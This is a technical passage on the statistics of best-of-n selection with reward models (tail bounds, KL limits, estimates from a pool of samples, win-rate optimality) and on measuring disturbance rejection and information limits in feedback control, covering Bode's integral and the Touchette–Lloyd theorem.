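Tighter limits need an assumption about the tails. The usual one is that the scores are sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Precisely, for every number t,

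ln(average of exp(t·(x − μ))) ≤ σ²t²/2

A normal distribution satisfies this with equality. For n scores with μ = 0 and σ = 1, exp(t·max) cannot exceed the sum of exp(t·score) over all n scores, so its average is at most n·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t limits the average maximum to (ln n)/t + t/2. The smallest value of this limit over t is √(2 ln n), which is 2.35 for n = 16. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the gap between √(2 ln n) and the true average maximum for normal scores shrinks to zero as n grows. It shrinks slowly, from 0.59 at n = 16 to a little under 0.5 at n = 1,024.

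The KL bound comes from an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any optimized distribution, and any positive t,

t·gain ≤ KL divergence + ln(baseline average of exp(t·(x − μ)))

For sub-Gaussian scores the last term is at most σ²t²/2. Dividing by t and again choosing the best t gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

with the KL divergence in nats. Best-of-16 has 1.84 nats, so its gain is at most 1.92σ.

| n | True gain, normal scores | KL bound | √(2 ln n) | Variance bound |
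|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 5.59 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 22.61 |

For normal scores, the KL bound is the tightest of these bounds when n is 4 or more. The variance bound is useful mainly when n is very small or when we know nothing about the tails of the score distribution.

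The derivation of the KL bound doesn't assume n draws, so the bound applies to any optimizer that shifts a distribution of scores, including a best-of-n selector, a retrained language model, and a controller whose outcomes somebody has scored. Researchers had already found in experiments that the score used for optimization rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs). Mroueh showed that the tails of the source distribution set this square-root limit, so no algorithm can exceed it. An optimizer can reach the limit by shifting the whole bell curve up. A shift of d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2 nats, and the gain then equals the bound.

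The σ in the KL bound must satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition, and for lopsided scores the ordinary standard deviation may be too small. Suppose 1% of a model's programs pass a test, with a pass scoring 1 and a failure 0, so the standard deviation is about 0.1. Best-of-100 passes 63% of the time, a gain of 6.3 standard deviations, but the bound computed with the standard deviation would allow only 2.1. Half the range of a bounded score is always a large enough σ. Here that is 0.5, which gives a correct but useless bound above 1, since the score can't rise by more than 1 anyway.

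### What heavier tails do

Exponential scores break the sub-Gaussian condition. Their best of n averages Hₙ, the harmonic number from the light bulbs, which grows like ln n instead of √(2 ln n). The gain of 2.38 for best-of-16 is already above the 1.92 that the KL bound would allow. For tails of this kind (sub-gamma, in the technical term) Mroueh adds a term:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL

where c measures how slowly the tail falls off. Exponential scores with mean 1 have σ = 1 and c = 1, so the limit for best-of-16 is 3.75. That is loose, but at least it is true.

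If scores follow a power law, so that a draw exceeds x with probability 1/x^α, the average winning score grows like n^(1/α) when α is above 1 and is infinite otherwise. With α = 3, eight times as many draws roughly double the average winning score. The baseline average of exp(t·x) is infinite for every positive t, so the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives no finite upper bound on the average winning score.

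An optimizer can make a large gain with a small KL divergence if the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose it makes an ordinary draw 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise picks from the top trillionth of the baseline. Its KL divergence is about 0.03 bits. It gains 17 standard deviations with the power law above, but less than 0.01 with normal scores. So we can infer a small gain from a small KL divergence only if we have reason to believe the tail is light. The problem is worse when the heavy tail is in a proxy's errors. Best-of-n is safer in this respect than optimizers in general, because the variance bound applies to it whenever the variance is finite.

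Extreme value theory sorts these cases into three families. Its central theorem, restated in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), says that if the highest of n scores, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of the three. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) matches normal scores to the Gumbel family, power laws to the Fréchet family, and bounded scores, such as those from a beta distribution, to the Weibull family. Scores in the same family can still improve at different rates as n grows, as normal and exponential scores do in the Gumbel family. Yano and colleagues also warn that the maximum of normal scores approaches its limiting distribution slowly, so the theory can be inaccurate at small n.

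If two sources have normally distributed scores, the one with the larger standard deviation has the higher expected best score once n is large enough, even if its mean is lower. Suppose one camera takes shots with mean sharpness 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The first camera's best shot is sharper on average with one shot or three (1.85 to 1.69 with three), but the second's is sharper with four (2.06 to 2.03) and with sixteen (3.53 to 2.77). *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that when a single source mixes two normal populations, the winner's score depends increasingly on the population with the larger variance as n grows.

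### An estimate from one pool of samples

With a reasonably large pool of samples, nobody needs to guess the distribution. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a system that answers questions with the help of a web browser, draws N samples once and averages the winner's score over every possible subset of size n. This needs fewer samples than running best-of-n many times and averaging the winners, because each run uses n samples to produce one number, and a different n requires a new set of runs.

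There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The i-th score wins a subset when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 scores below it, so its weight is

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the average best-of-n score, and the same pool serves for every n up to N.

Suppose five photographs score 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 for sharpness. There are ten pairs. The lowest score never wins a pair, and the others win one, two, three and four pairs, so the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimate for best-of-2 is

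0.1×5 + 0.2×6 + 0.3×8 + 0.4×13 = 9.3

against a plain average of 7, for a gain of 2.3. The same five photographs give 10.8 for best-of-3, 12.0 for best-of-4 and 13 for best-of-5.

The method also works when one score is used to pick the winner and another to judge it. It then sorts the answers by the first score and takes the weighted sum of the second. Nakano and colleagues used it this way, choosing answers with one reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) and grading them with another that was trained separately. They computed an estimate for each question and averaged over questions. The estimates predicted human preferences well for n up to 64, although the researchers expected them to be too high for sufficiently large n.

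### How the estimate goes wrong

In the best-of-n estimate from a pool of N samples, the top score has weight n/N. With 512 samples, that is 3% for best-of-16 and 50% for best-of-256. When n = N, the estimate is the pool's maximum. A quick check is to delete the top score and recompute the estimate. In the example with five photographs, this lowers the best-of-2 estimate from 9.3 to 6.8, so five photographs were far too few. If scores are normally distributed, 512 samples keep the standard error for best-of-16 below about 0.1 standard deviations, but heavier-tailed distributions require more samples.

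Predicting the score for n larger than N requires a model of the upper tail. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, assume that this tail follows a normal curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. They compute the mean and variance of the top scores and find the normal curve whose upper tail has the same mean and variance. If the top tenth of a photographer's shots average 8.51 with a standard deviation of 0.82, the matching curve has mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The predicted score for best-of-1,024 is 5 + 2×3.25 = 11.5.

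Li and colleagues proved that, if the assumption holds, the error with m samples shrinks roughly like √(ln N/m) for a target of N draws. Their main example uses two sets of 5,000 scores that a reward model gave to a small language model's partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bodies of the two distributions were irregular, but their upper tails looked normal, which suggests the assumption may hold for reward models of that kind. However, 5,000 samples contain almost no information about events rarer than one in 5,000, so a prediction for a million draws depends mostly on the assumption.

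A score with a ceiling causes a different error. If 5% of shots get full marks, best-of-16 reaches the ceiling 56% of the time and best-of-64 reaches it 96% of the time. The estimated gain then levels off, even if some of the full-mark shots are much better than others. Many samples tied at the top of the pool are a sign of this error. A finer score would show whether better shots remain to be found.

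Correlated samples are harder to spot. Suppose the photographer takes each set of sixteen shots in one burst, with the same light and the same shaky hand, and any two shots in a burst have a correlation of 0.5. The gain falls by a factor of √0.5, from 1.77 to 1.25, about what six independent shots would give. An estimate from a pool of many bursts misses this drop and is close to 1.77, because a random subset mostly mixes shots from different bursts. Comparing the estimate with the average winning score in the actual bursts shows the difference. The limit √(2 ln n) still holds for correlated samples, since its derivation doesn't assume independence.

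### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

A selector that moves the distribution as little as possible for a given improvement is less likely to disturb other properties of the output. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked how well best-of-n does by this standard when improvement means win rate. They first found the best possible distribution. It multiplies the baseline probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where u is the output's percentile and c sets the strength. For continuous scores their formulas simplify to

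win rate = 1 − 1/c + 1/(eᶜ − 1)

KL divergence = ln c − 1 + c/(eᶜ − 1) − ln(1 − e⁻ᶜ)

At the KL divergence of best-of-16, c is 17.03 and the best possible win rate is 94.13%, while best-of-16 achieves 94.12%. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the best possible win rate is 67.6% and best-of-2 achieves 66.7%. This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' finding that the difference never reaches one percentage point. The win rates are close because uⁿ⁻¹ is almost the same curve as an exponential in u near the top of the range.

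With few possible outputs, the win rate falls short of n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues showed that if ties count as half a win and the best output has baseline probability ε, the win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2, which is 75% for two equally likely outputs. In an example with three outputs, they found that best-of-n and the optimal method could produce very different distributions but still have nearly identical trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence.

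Best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, but it can fall well short of the largest possible gain in average score. Win rate is the average percentile, so its near-optimality carries over fully only to uniform scores. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, the largest possible gain for normal scores is 1.92, and best-of-16 achieves 1.77, or 92% of it. For exponential scores, the largest possible gain is 3.29, and best-of-16 achieves 2.38, or 72%. Soft best-of-n can close this gap by approaching the tilted distribution. When scores lie between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that its relative shortfall in average score at a fixed temperature shrinks like 1/n.

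Which of the two measures matters more depends on where the scores come from. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers, and those choices show which answer is better but not by how much. They also caution against relying too heavily on the KL divergence, because response length in their experiments varied a great deal in ways the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

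*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) extends the case for win rate to imperfect reward models. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues measured a reward model's error by its average squared distance from the true reward, and found best-of-n suboptimal for the average true reward. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the reward model misjudges which of two responses is better. Under that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n makes the best possible use of its samples for win rate. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the reward model and concern different targets. In both analyses, best-of-n remains vulnerable when n is too large.

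## Measuring how well a controller rejects disturbances

Control engineers measure how well a controller rejects disturbances by comparing the error with the controller working to the error without it. The measurements so far have all started from n, the number of candidates in best-of-n selection, but a controller has no candidates to count.

### Error with and without control

Opening the loop means cutting the link between sensor and actuator, so that the controller's action no longer depends on the error. With the loop open, the temperature-like error of the running example has a variance of 5.26. The rule that removes the most variance is

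u(t) = −0.9x(t)

This controller cancels the nine tenths of the error that the room would otherwise carry into the next step. That leaves x(t+1) = w(t), so each error equals the latest disturbance and has variance 1. A controller can do better only if it learns of disturbances in advance, because w(t) arrives after the controller has chosen u(t).

The variance ratio is therefore 5.26. Engineers usually quote it in decibels, as 10·log₁₀(5.26) = 7.2. The ratio of typical errors, 2.29 to 1, gives the same figure when the multiplier is 20 instead of 10. A normal distribution with variance V has an entropy of ½·log₂(2πeV) bits, so closing the loop also lowers the entropy of the error at any one moment by ½·log₂(5.26) = 1.20 bits. One bit corresponds to 6.02 decibels. Converting these bits to an equivalent n requires further assumptions, which a later section covers.

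Variance measures spread around the average. If a thermostat holds a room steadily three degrees too cold, the temperature has almost no variance, so the tester should average the squared distance from the target instead. In the running example, the two measures are equal because the average error is zero. Someone who cares mainly about large errors might prefer to measure how often they occur. In the example, the error exceeds 2 units 38% of the time with the loop open and 4.6% of the time with it closed.

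Opening the loop does little harm in a room, but it would destroy an aircraft that cannot fly without its controller. Engineers can instead calculate the open-loop variance from a model, but small errors in the model can change the result a lot. If the room really keeps 0.85 of its error per step instead of 0.9, the open-loop variance is 3.60 and the controller reduces it by 5.6 decibels. If the room keeps 0.95, the open-loop variance is 10.3 and the reduction is 10.1 decibels.

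Even where opening the loop is safe, the open-loop record has to be long because successive uncontrolled errors have a correlation of 0.9. A record of 1,000 errors gives about as precise an estimate of their variance as 105 independent readings would. With 1,000 steps in each condition, the 7.2-decibel estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 decibels.

### The sensitivity function

A variance ratio combines the effects of slow and fast disturbances in a single number. To separate them, engineers treat a disturbance as a sum of waves of different frequencies and examine how the loop changes each wave.

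Let d be the error that the room would have with the loop open and y the error with the loop closed. The loop's gain, L, is the factor by which a wave changes on one trip around the loop, from the error through the controller and the room and back to the error. The controller subtracts its correction, so y = d − L·y, which gives

y = S·d, where S = 1/(1 + L)

A sensitivity function S of 0.1 at some frequency means that control shrinks the error tenfold there, and a value above 1 means that control increases the error.

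Suppose an open door cools the room by 1 unit at every step. A steady push of 1 unit moves the uncontrolled room by 10 units, and the controller pushes back by 0.9 times the error, so L = 9 and S = 0.1. The error settles at 10 units without control and at 1 unit with it. Now suppose the disturbance alternates between warming and cooling the room by 1 unit. Then L is −0.47 and S is 1.9, and the error swings by 0.53 units in each direction without control and by 1 unit with it. In the uncontrolled room, the error left over from one step partly cancels the next disturbance. The controller removes that leftover error, so the next disturbance has its full effect.

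For waves in between, L is a complex number, because a wave is delayed as well as resized on its way around the loop. The size of S in the running example is

|S| = √(1.81 − 1.8·cos ω)

where ω is the angle the wave advances in one step, from 0 for a constant disturbance to π for an alternating one. The formula has a simple counterpart in time. For the same disturbances, the controlled error equals the uncontrolled error minus nine tenths of its previous value. Slow waves nearly cancel in that subtraction and fast ones add up. The crossover comes at waves that repeat about every 5.7 steps, and the faster waves, which control amplifies, take up 65% of the frequency range. A tester who used a single wave as the disturbance could truthfully report anything from 20 decibels of improvement to 5.6 decibels of harm.

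An engineer can measure the sensitivity function, S, with the loop closed. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) explains that S is also the factor that relates a change in the target to the resulting error. If someone raises the target in the running example by 1 unit, the temperature rises by 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1. Moving the target up and down at different speeds gives the rest of S. This method works only if the controller responds only to the gap between the target and the reading.

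This definition of S applies to linear loops, in which doubling the disturbance doubles the error. *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* (Martins, Dahleh and Doyle, 2007) uses a version that also covers nonlinear controllers, which is the square root of the error's power divided by the disturbance's power at each frequency. For a nonlinear controller, this ratio can change with the disturbance, so a measured value applies only to the conditions tested.

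| Measurement | Running example | What it needs | Disturbances it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, open and closed | 2.29 and 1 | a safe way to open the loop, or a model | those present in each run |
| Variance ratio, or decibels | 5.26, or 7.2 dB | the same | the same kind and strength in both runs |
| Entropy reduction at one moment | 1.20 bits | the same | as above, with normal errors |
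| Sensitivity function | 0.1 to 1.9 | a model of L, or a test signal | any, if the loop is linear |

The variance ratio can be calculated from S if the disturbance is known. The closed-loop variance is |S|² times the power of the uncontrolled error, averaged over frequency. Designers often weight S in a similar way, an approach called weighted sensitivity in the control course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

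### Bode's integral

No choice of controller could have made S small at every frequency. In 1945 the engineer Hendrik Bode published a constraint on the logarithm of S for continuous-time systems. In discrete time, for a system that is stable without control and a controller whose action takes at least one step to affect the error, it becomes

(1/2π) ∫ ln|S| dω = 0

with the integral taken once around the full range of frequencies. The logarithms average to zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires amplification at others.

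Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a short proof based on a standard integral. The average of ln(1 − 2a·cos ω + a²) over all frequencies is 0 when a is between −1 and 1, and ln(a²) when a is outside that range. In the running example, |S|² equals 1 − 2a·cos ω + a² with a = 0.9, so the average of ln|S|² is zero.

For larger systems the proof uses poles, the numbers that determine how errors grow or fade when nothing disturbs the system. The uncontrolled room has one pole, at 0.9, and the controlled room has its pole at 0. A pole of size above 1 means that errors grow by themselves. |S|² is a fraction with one factor like the one above in the numerator for each open-loop pole, and one in the denominator for each closed-loop pole. If the controlled system is stable, all the closed-loop poles have size below 1 and contribute nothing. Only unstable open-loop poles p are left, and the average becomes

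(1/2π) ∫ ln|S| dω = Σ ln|p|

which is positive. In Emami-Naeini and de Roover's example of a magnetic levitation system, the unstable pole has size 1.22, so the average of ln|S| is 0.2 nats for every stabilizing controller.

The constraint is mild if the controller must suppress only a narrow range of frequencies. Iglesias and Zang (2002), in *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, show how the required amplification grows as that range widens. Suppose the controller must shrink errors at least tenfold over the lowest tenth of all frequencies. If the amplification is spread evenly over the other nine tenths, it need only be a factor of 1.29. If the controller must do the same over the lowest quarter, the peak of |S| is at least 2.15, and over the lowest half it is at least 10.

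Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that designers cannot in practice make the amplification negligible by spreading it over the infinite frequency range of continuous time, because that would require precise control of the loop's response at very high frequencies, where real hardware does not behave predictably. Mohtadi, in *Bode's integral theorem for discrete-time systems*, finds that sampling faster also brings little further improvement beyond a certain frequency.

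Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. In some flight conditions, a deviation in its pitch grew by a factor of e every sixth of a second, which corresponds to an unstable pole of p = 6 per second. The aircraft's structure and computers gave usable control only up to about Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, and the designers wanted good performance up to Ω₁ = 3. For a sensitivity function that rises steadily up to Ω₁ and then stays flat up to Ωₐ, the continuous-time version of Bode's integral gives

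ln(peak of S) = (πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ

or a peak of 1.73, close to the 1.75 that Stein reports. That was too high for the standard military requirement on how much extra lag a loop must tolerate, a phase margin of 45 degrees. Stein's best design reached 35. Several teams had searched for an acceptable controller with modern design software and found none, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. Measurements in flight closely matched the loop that Stein had derived from the integral.

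Balancing a stick on a hand works the same way. A shorter stick falls faster, and Stein estimates that people can control motion only up to about 2 cycles per second. He calculates that the smallest achievable sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

Bode's integral can also be used to measure rejection without choosing a particular disturbance. Martins and Dahleh (2011), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, split the integral and use only the part where |S| is below 1. In the running example, that part contributes −0.42 bits to the average of log₂|S|, and the amplified frequencies contribute +0.42. How negative the attenuated part can be also depends on how much information reaches the controller, which the next section covers.

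### Entropy at a moment and entropy per step

Bode's integral implies that a controller's gains and losses cancel on average. This seems to conflict with the 1.20 bits of entropy that the controller removed.

The 1.20-bit reduction applies to an observer who sees one error and none of the earlier ones, for whom the error's entropy is 3.25 bits with the loop open and 2.05 bits with it closed. Both entropies depend on the unit of temperature, but their difference does not. For an observer who has seen all the earlier errors, the entropy is 2.05 bits in both cases. In the uncontrolled room, this observer knows that the next error will be nine tenths of the last one plus w, so only w is uncertain. In the controlled room, successive errors are independent, so knowing the earlier ones doesn't help predict the next.

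Control did not change the entropy rate, which is the entropy that each new error adds given all the earlier ones. The 1.20 bits were the mutual information between one uncontrolled error and the next. The controller used this dependence to remove the predictable part of the error, leaving only the unpredictable part.

Iglesias and Zang showed that Bode's integral can be written in terms of entropy: for a linear loop, the average logarithm of |S| equals the entropy rate of the error minus that of the disturbance. They extended the case where this difference is zero to a class of nonlinear systems, and concluded that the result comes from causality, meaning that a controller can respond only to what has already happened. Martins and colleagues proved more generally that, without advance information about the disturbance, the entropy rate of the error is at least that of the disturbance for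 any causal controller, even if the controller is nonlinear or changes over time.

Advance information about the disturbance lowers the limit. If the controller knew w(t) before choosing u(t), it could cancel the error completely. A partial forecast helps in proportion to the information it gives, so a forecast that gives 1 bit per step could at best reduce the variance from 1 to 0.25. Martins and colleagues give sight and hearing as examples, because they let animals notice something before it reaches them.

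Without a forecast, the randomness can "only be re-allocated in time or in frequency" (Martins and Dahleh, 2008, *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*). In the uncontrolled room, the error's power ranges from 100 at the slowest frequency to 0.28 at the fastest. Control makes it 1 at every frequency. The geometric mean of the power is 1 in both cases, as Bode's integral requires, but the ordinary average, which is the variance, falls from 5.26 to 1. An ordinary average is never below the geometric mean, and the two are equal only when the power is the same at every frequency. Feedback therefore cannot reduce the variance below 1, which the running controller has already reached.

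*Three laws of feedback systems* (Fang, 2014) expresses the floor in terms of spectral flatness, the geometric mean of the power across frequencies divided by its arithmetic mean. The uncontrolled error has a flatness of 0.19 and a variance of 5.26, so the floor is 0.19 × 5.26 = 1. If the uncontrolled error has equal power at every frequency, its flatness is 1 and a linear controller cannot reduce its variance. In an unstable system, the floor rises by a factor of p² for each unstable pole p.

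A change in the disturbance can therefore turn a good controller into a harmful one. Suppose each disturbance in the running example is a fresh random push of variance 1 minus nine tenths of the previous random push. The uncontrolled errors are then independent with variance 1. The rule u = −0.9x, which was the best possible for the original disturbance, now raises the variance to 1.81, a loss of 2.6 decibels. The room, the controller and the sensitivity function are all unchanged, so a rejection figure is incomplete without a description of the disturbance.

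### How the ratio goes wrong

If the room's coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.9, an uncontrolled error grows without limit and the open-loop variance is infinite. A finite test still gives a finite variance, which is 85 after ten steps and 3,338 after twenty if the room starts on target. A controller that holds the variance at 1 therefore scores 19 decibels if the test ends after ten steps and 35 if it ends after twenty.

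One remedy is to use a weak controller as the baseline instead of no controller. Among rules that set the action in proportion to the error, u = −0.37x stabilizes this system with the least effort and gives a variance of 3.27. The rule u = −1.2x reduces the variance to 1, an improvement of 5.1 decibels. Once both variances have settled, this improvement doesn't depend on the length of the test. Another remedy is to report the controlled error in its own units, along with the sensitivity function.

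Actuator limits make the ratio depend on the size of the disturbances. Suppose the heating and cooling in the original room can supply at most 1 unit per step. After a sudden error of 50 units, the rule u = −0.9x requires 45 units at once, and the room takes 17 steps to return to its target instead of one. A test with small disturbances would not reveal this. In the unstable version of the room, once the error exceeds 5 units, it grows each step by more than the 1 unit the controller can remove, and the room can't recover unless a disturbance happens to reduce the error.

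Stein makes the same point for any unstable system with limited control. In his simulations, the X-29 aircraft responded steadily to small commands, but a slightly larger one pushed its control surfaces to their maximum speed and the motion diverged. He links this to the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen fighter prototype, although he relied on press reports because the official investigation had not finished.

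Testing the controller in a quiet period can also inflate the ratio. If the controller runs in a mild week, when disturbances have a quarter of their usual variance, and the open-loop record comes from an ordinary week, the ratio is 21 instead of 5.26, or 13.2 decibels instead of 7.2. A disconnected thermostat would score 6 decibels in that comparison. Switching the controller on and off in randomly ordered blocks prevents this error, provided each block is long enough for the variance to settle. If both conditions are equally quiet, the ratio can be right, but the test doesn't show how the controller handles a storm.

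Passive damping can make a controller look more effective than it is. In ten steps the uncontrolled room loses 65% of any error through its walls. Someone who pushes the temperature off target and times its return would credit that loss to the thermostat, even if the thermostat were unplugged. Comparison with an open loop avoids this mistake, but only if the passive parts stay in place when the controller is disconnected. Suppose an installer adds a heavy radiator together with the controller, and the radiator alone reduces the fraction of the error that the room keeps per step from 0.9 to 0.6. The variance then falls from 5.26 to 1.56 without any sensing. This accounts for 5.3 of the 7.2 decibels, and feedback contributes only the other 1.9.

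A controller with the rule u = −0.3x in the original room would produce the same errors as the radiator, so no analysis of the temperature record alone could tell them apart. Demski's bottle cap, which holds water in without a sensor or an actuator, raises the same difficulty. The tester can resolve it by recording the error with the equipment absent, then installed but switched off, and then running. Only the change in error between switched off and running measures feedback.

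### What to report beside the ratio

Two controllers with the same ratio can differ greatly in effort and safety. The table uses the rule u = −k·x and the original room.

| k | Error variance | Improvement (dB) | Entropy reduction at a moment (bits) | Variance of control action | Peak of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 5.3 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 6.5 | 1.07 | 0.30 | 1.36 |
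| 0.9 | 1.00 | 7.2 | 1.20 | 0.81 | 1.90 |
| 1.3 | 1.19 | 6.5 | 1.07 | 2.01 | 3.17 |

The controllers with k = 0.5 and k = 1.3 have the same variance ratio, but the second overcorrects at every step and uses almost seven times as much control effort, measured by the variance of its action. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly triples the effort and improves disturbance rejection by another 0.8 decibels. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of fuel and wear, so a report should include both the effort and the share of time the actuator spends at its limits.

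Effort also varies with frequency. In *Principles of feedback design*, Chen gives the action caused by a disturbance as −C/(1 + PC) times the uncontrolled error, where C is the controller's gain and P is the response of the system it controls. Since PC is the loop's gain, this factor equals −C·S. A high peak in S therefore means wasted effort, because the actuator works hardest relative to the disturbance at the frequencies where it amplifies errors.

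The peak also indicates how close the loop is to instability. As Emami-Naeini and de Roover explain, 1/|S| is the distance between L and −1, the value at which the loop would sustain an oscillation by itself. In this room, the loop becomes unstable at k = 1.9. A heater 46% stronger than specified would therefore make the loop unstable with k = 1.3, while with k = 0.5 the loop would stay stable until the heater was nearly four times as strong as specified.

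A controller has to do more than reject disturbances. *Requirements*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, also lists limited injection of measurement noise, robustness to errors in the model, and good response to commands. Measurement noise affects the ratio too, because the controller acts on the sensor's reading and passes some of the sensor's error into the room. If the same sensor also measures the result, part of that effect may not appear in the measurements. A later section examines this problem.

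A usable report gives the average squared error around the target with the loop open and with it closed, in the original units, along with the ratio and its standard error. It describes the open-loop condition, including any passive equipment left in place, and states how long each run lasted. It also gives the strength and frequency content of the disturbances during the test, the control effort, and a plot of |S| or at least its peak. If opening the loop was impossible, the report should give the model used to estimate the baseline and the range of ratios that plausible errors in the model would produce.

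## How much a controller must observe

In the previous section, a heavy radiator and a weak thermostat produced identical errors. Only the thermostat needs information about the temperature, so we can tell them apart by measuring that information, provided we know how the room behaves without the controller. For some results, we can also work out the least information a controller needs to achieve them.

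### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that the information a controller gathers limits the entropy it can remove. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts, A the action, and Y the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. I(X;A) is the mutual information between the state and the action, which is zero for an open-loop controller. B is the most entropy any open-loop controller could remove, starting from any distribution of states.

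Touchette and Lloyd's standard example is a single bit that the controller can flip or leave alone, like a coin under a cup. Someone who can't see the coin can't reduce its entropy by turning it over, so B is 0. Someone who looks first can always leave it heads up. If the coin was fair, this removes 1 bit of entropy and uses 1 bit of information. If the rules also allowed replacing the coin with one that is heads up, nobody would need to look. B would then be 1 bit, and a coin that always ended up heads wouldn't show that anyone had looked.

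The first proof relied on the conservation of entropy in a closed system. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a more direct one, which treats a closed-loop controller as a set of open-loop controllers. Take all the cases in which the controller chooses some action a. The states in those cases have their own distribution, usually narrower than the original one. Within those cases the action is always the same, so the controller does exactly what an open-loop controller would do from that narrower distribution. It therefore removes at most B:

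H(X|A=a) − H(Y|A=a) ≤ B

This holds for every action, so it also holds on average:

H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is, on average, at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. H(Y) is therefore at least H(Y|A), and

H(X|A) − H(Y) ≤ B

Adding I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A) to both sides gives the theorem. To find B, we only need to check controllers that always take the same action, because choosing actions at random never removes more entropy than the best single action.

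A controller can waste information it has. Suppose the person looking at the coin misreads it one time in ten and turns it over whenever they read tails. If the coin is fair, this removes 0.53 bits of entropy, which is all the information the look provides. If the coin was already heads nine times in ten, the look still provides 0.21 bits, but acting on it removes no entropy, because the person turns over as many heads by mistake as they correct tails.

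Touchette and Lloyd found similar waste in controllers that subtract a noisy reading from the error. Suppose the error has a variance of 5.26, the thermometer's noise has a variance of 1, and the heater can shift the temperature by any amount instantly. The reading carries 1.32 bits about the error. Subtracting the full reading leaves the thermometer's noise as the new error and removes 1.20 bits. Subtracting 84% of the reading leaves an error variance of 0.84 and removes the full 1.32 bits.

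### A guessing game

Researchers in agent theory have used a guessing game to explain the theorem. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player types in a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The player tries to make the printed string as predictable as possible.

A blind player, who sees none of the digits, can do no better than type the same string every time, say 11111. The computer then prints 00000 whether it picked 11111 or 00000, so 00000 appears twice in 32 rounds on average instead of once. This removes only 0.06 bits of uncertainty. But B allows any starting distribution. Typing 11111 can erase at most the uncertainty about which of those two strings the computer picked. If the computer picks only between them, with equal chances, that uncertainty is one bit, so B is 1.

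Now let the player see the first few digits, copy them, and fill in the rest with 1s.

| Digits seen | Entropy removed (bits) | Information certified (bits) | Actual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 1.17 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5 |

The certified information is the entropy removed minus B, or zero if that is negative. In the game, a player with 4 bits of information about the computer's string removes 2.17 bits of entropy. An observer who knows the rules and sees this reduction, but not what the player types, can conclude that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information about the string.

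The missing 2.83 bits have two causes. After a wrong guess, the computer's output reveals what the player typed, since the first four digits are the same. Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) in the proof leaves this out and loses 1.89 bits. The other 0.94 bits are lost because the theorem allows for a full bit of blind entropy removal per action, but most of this player's guesses achieve none. For example, a player who has seen 1011 knows that the string is 10110 or 10111 and types 10111. The computer then prints 10110 or 00000, so there are still two equally likely results. An observer who also knew the player's guesses could recover the 1.89 bits, but could usually work out the mutual information directly.

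Changing the starting distribution is more useful. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits is always right. The starting entropy is 4 bits, the final entropy is zero, and the theorem certifies 4 − 1 = 3 bits. An experimenter who can choose the starting states should therefore try several distributions and keep the highest certificate.

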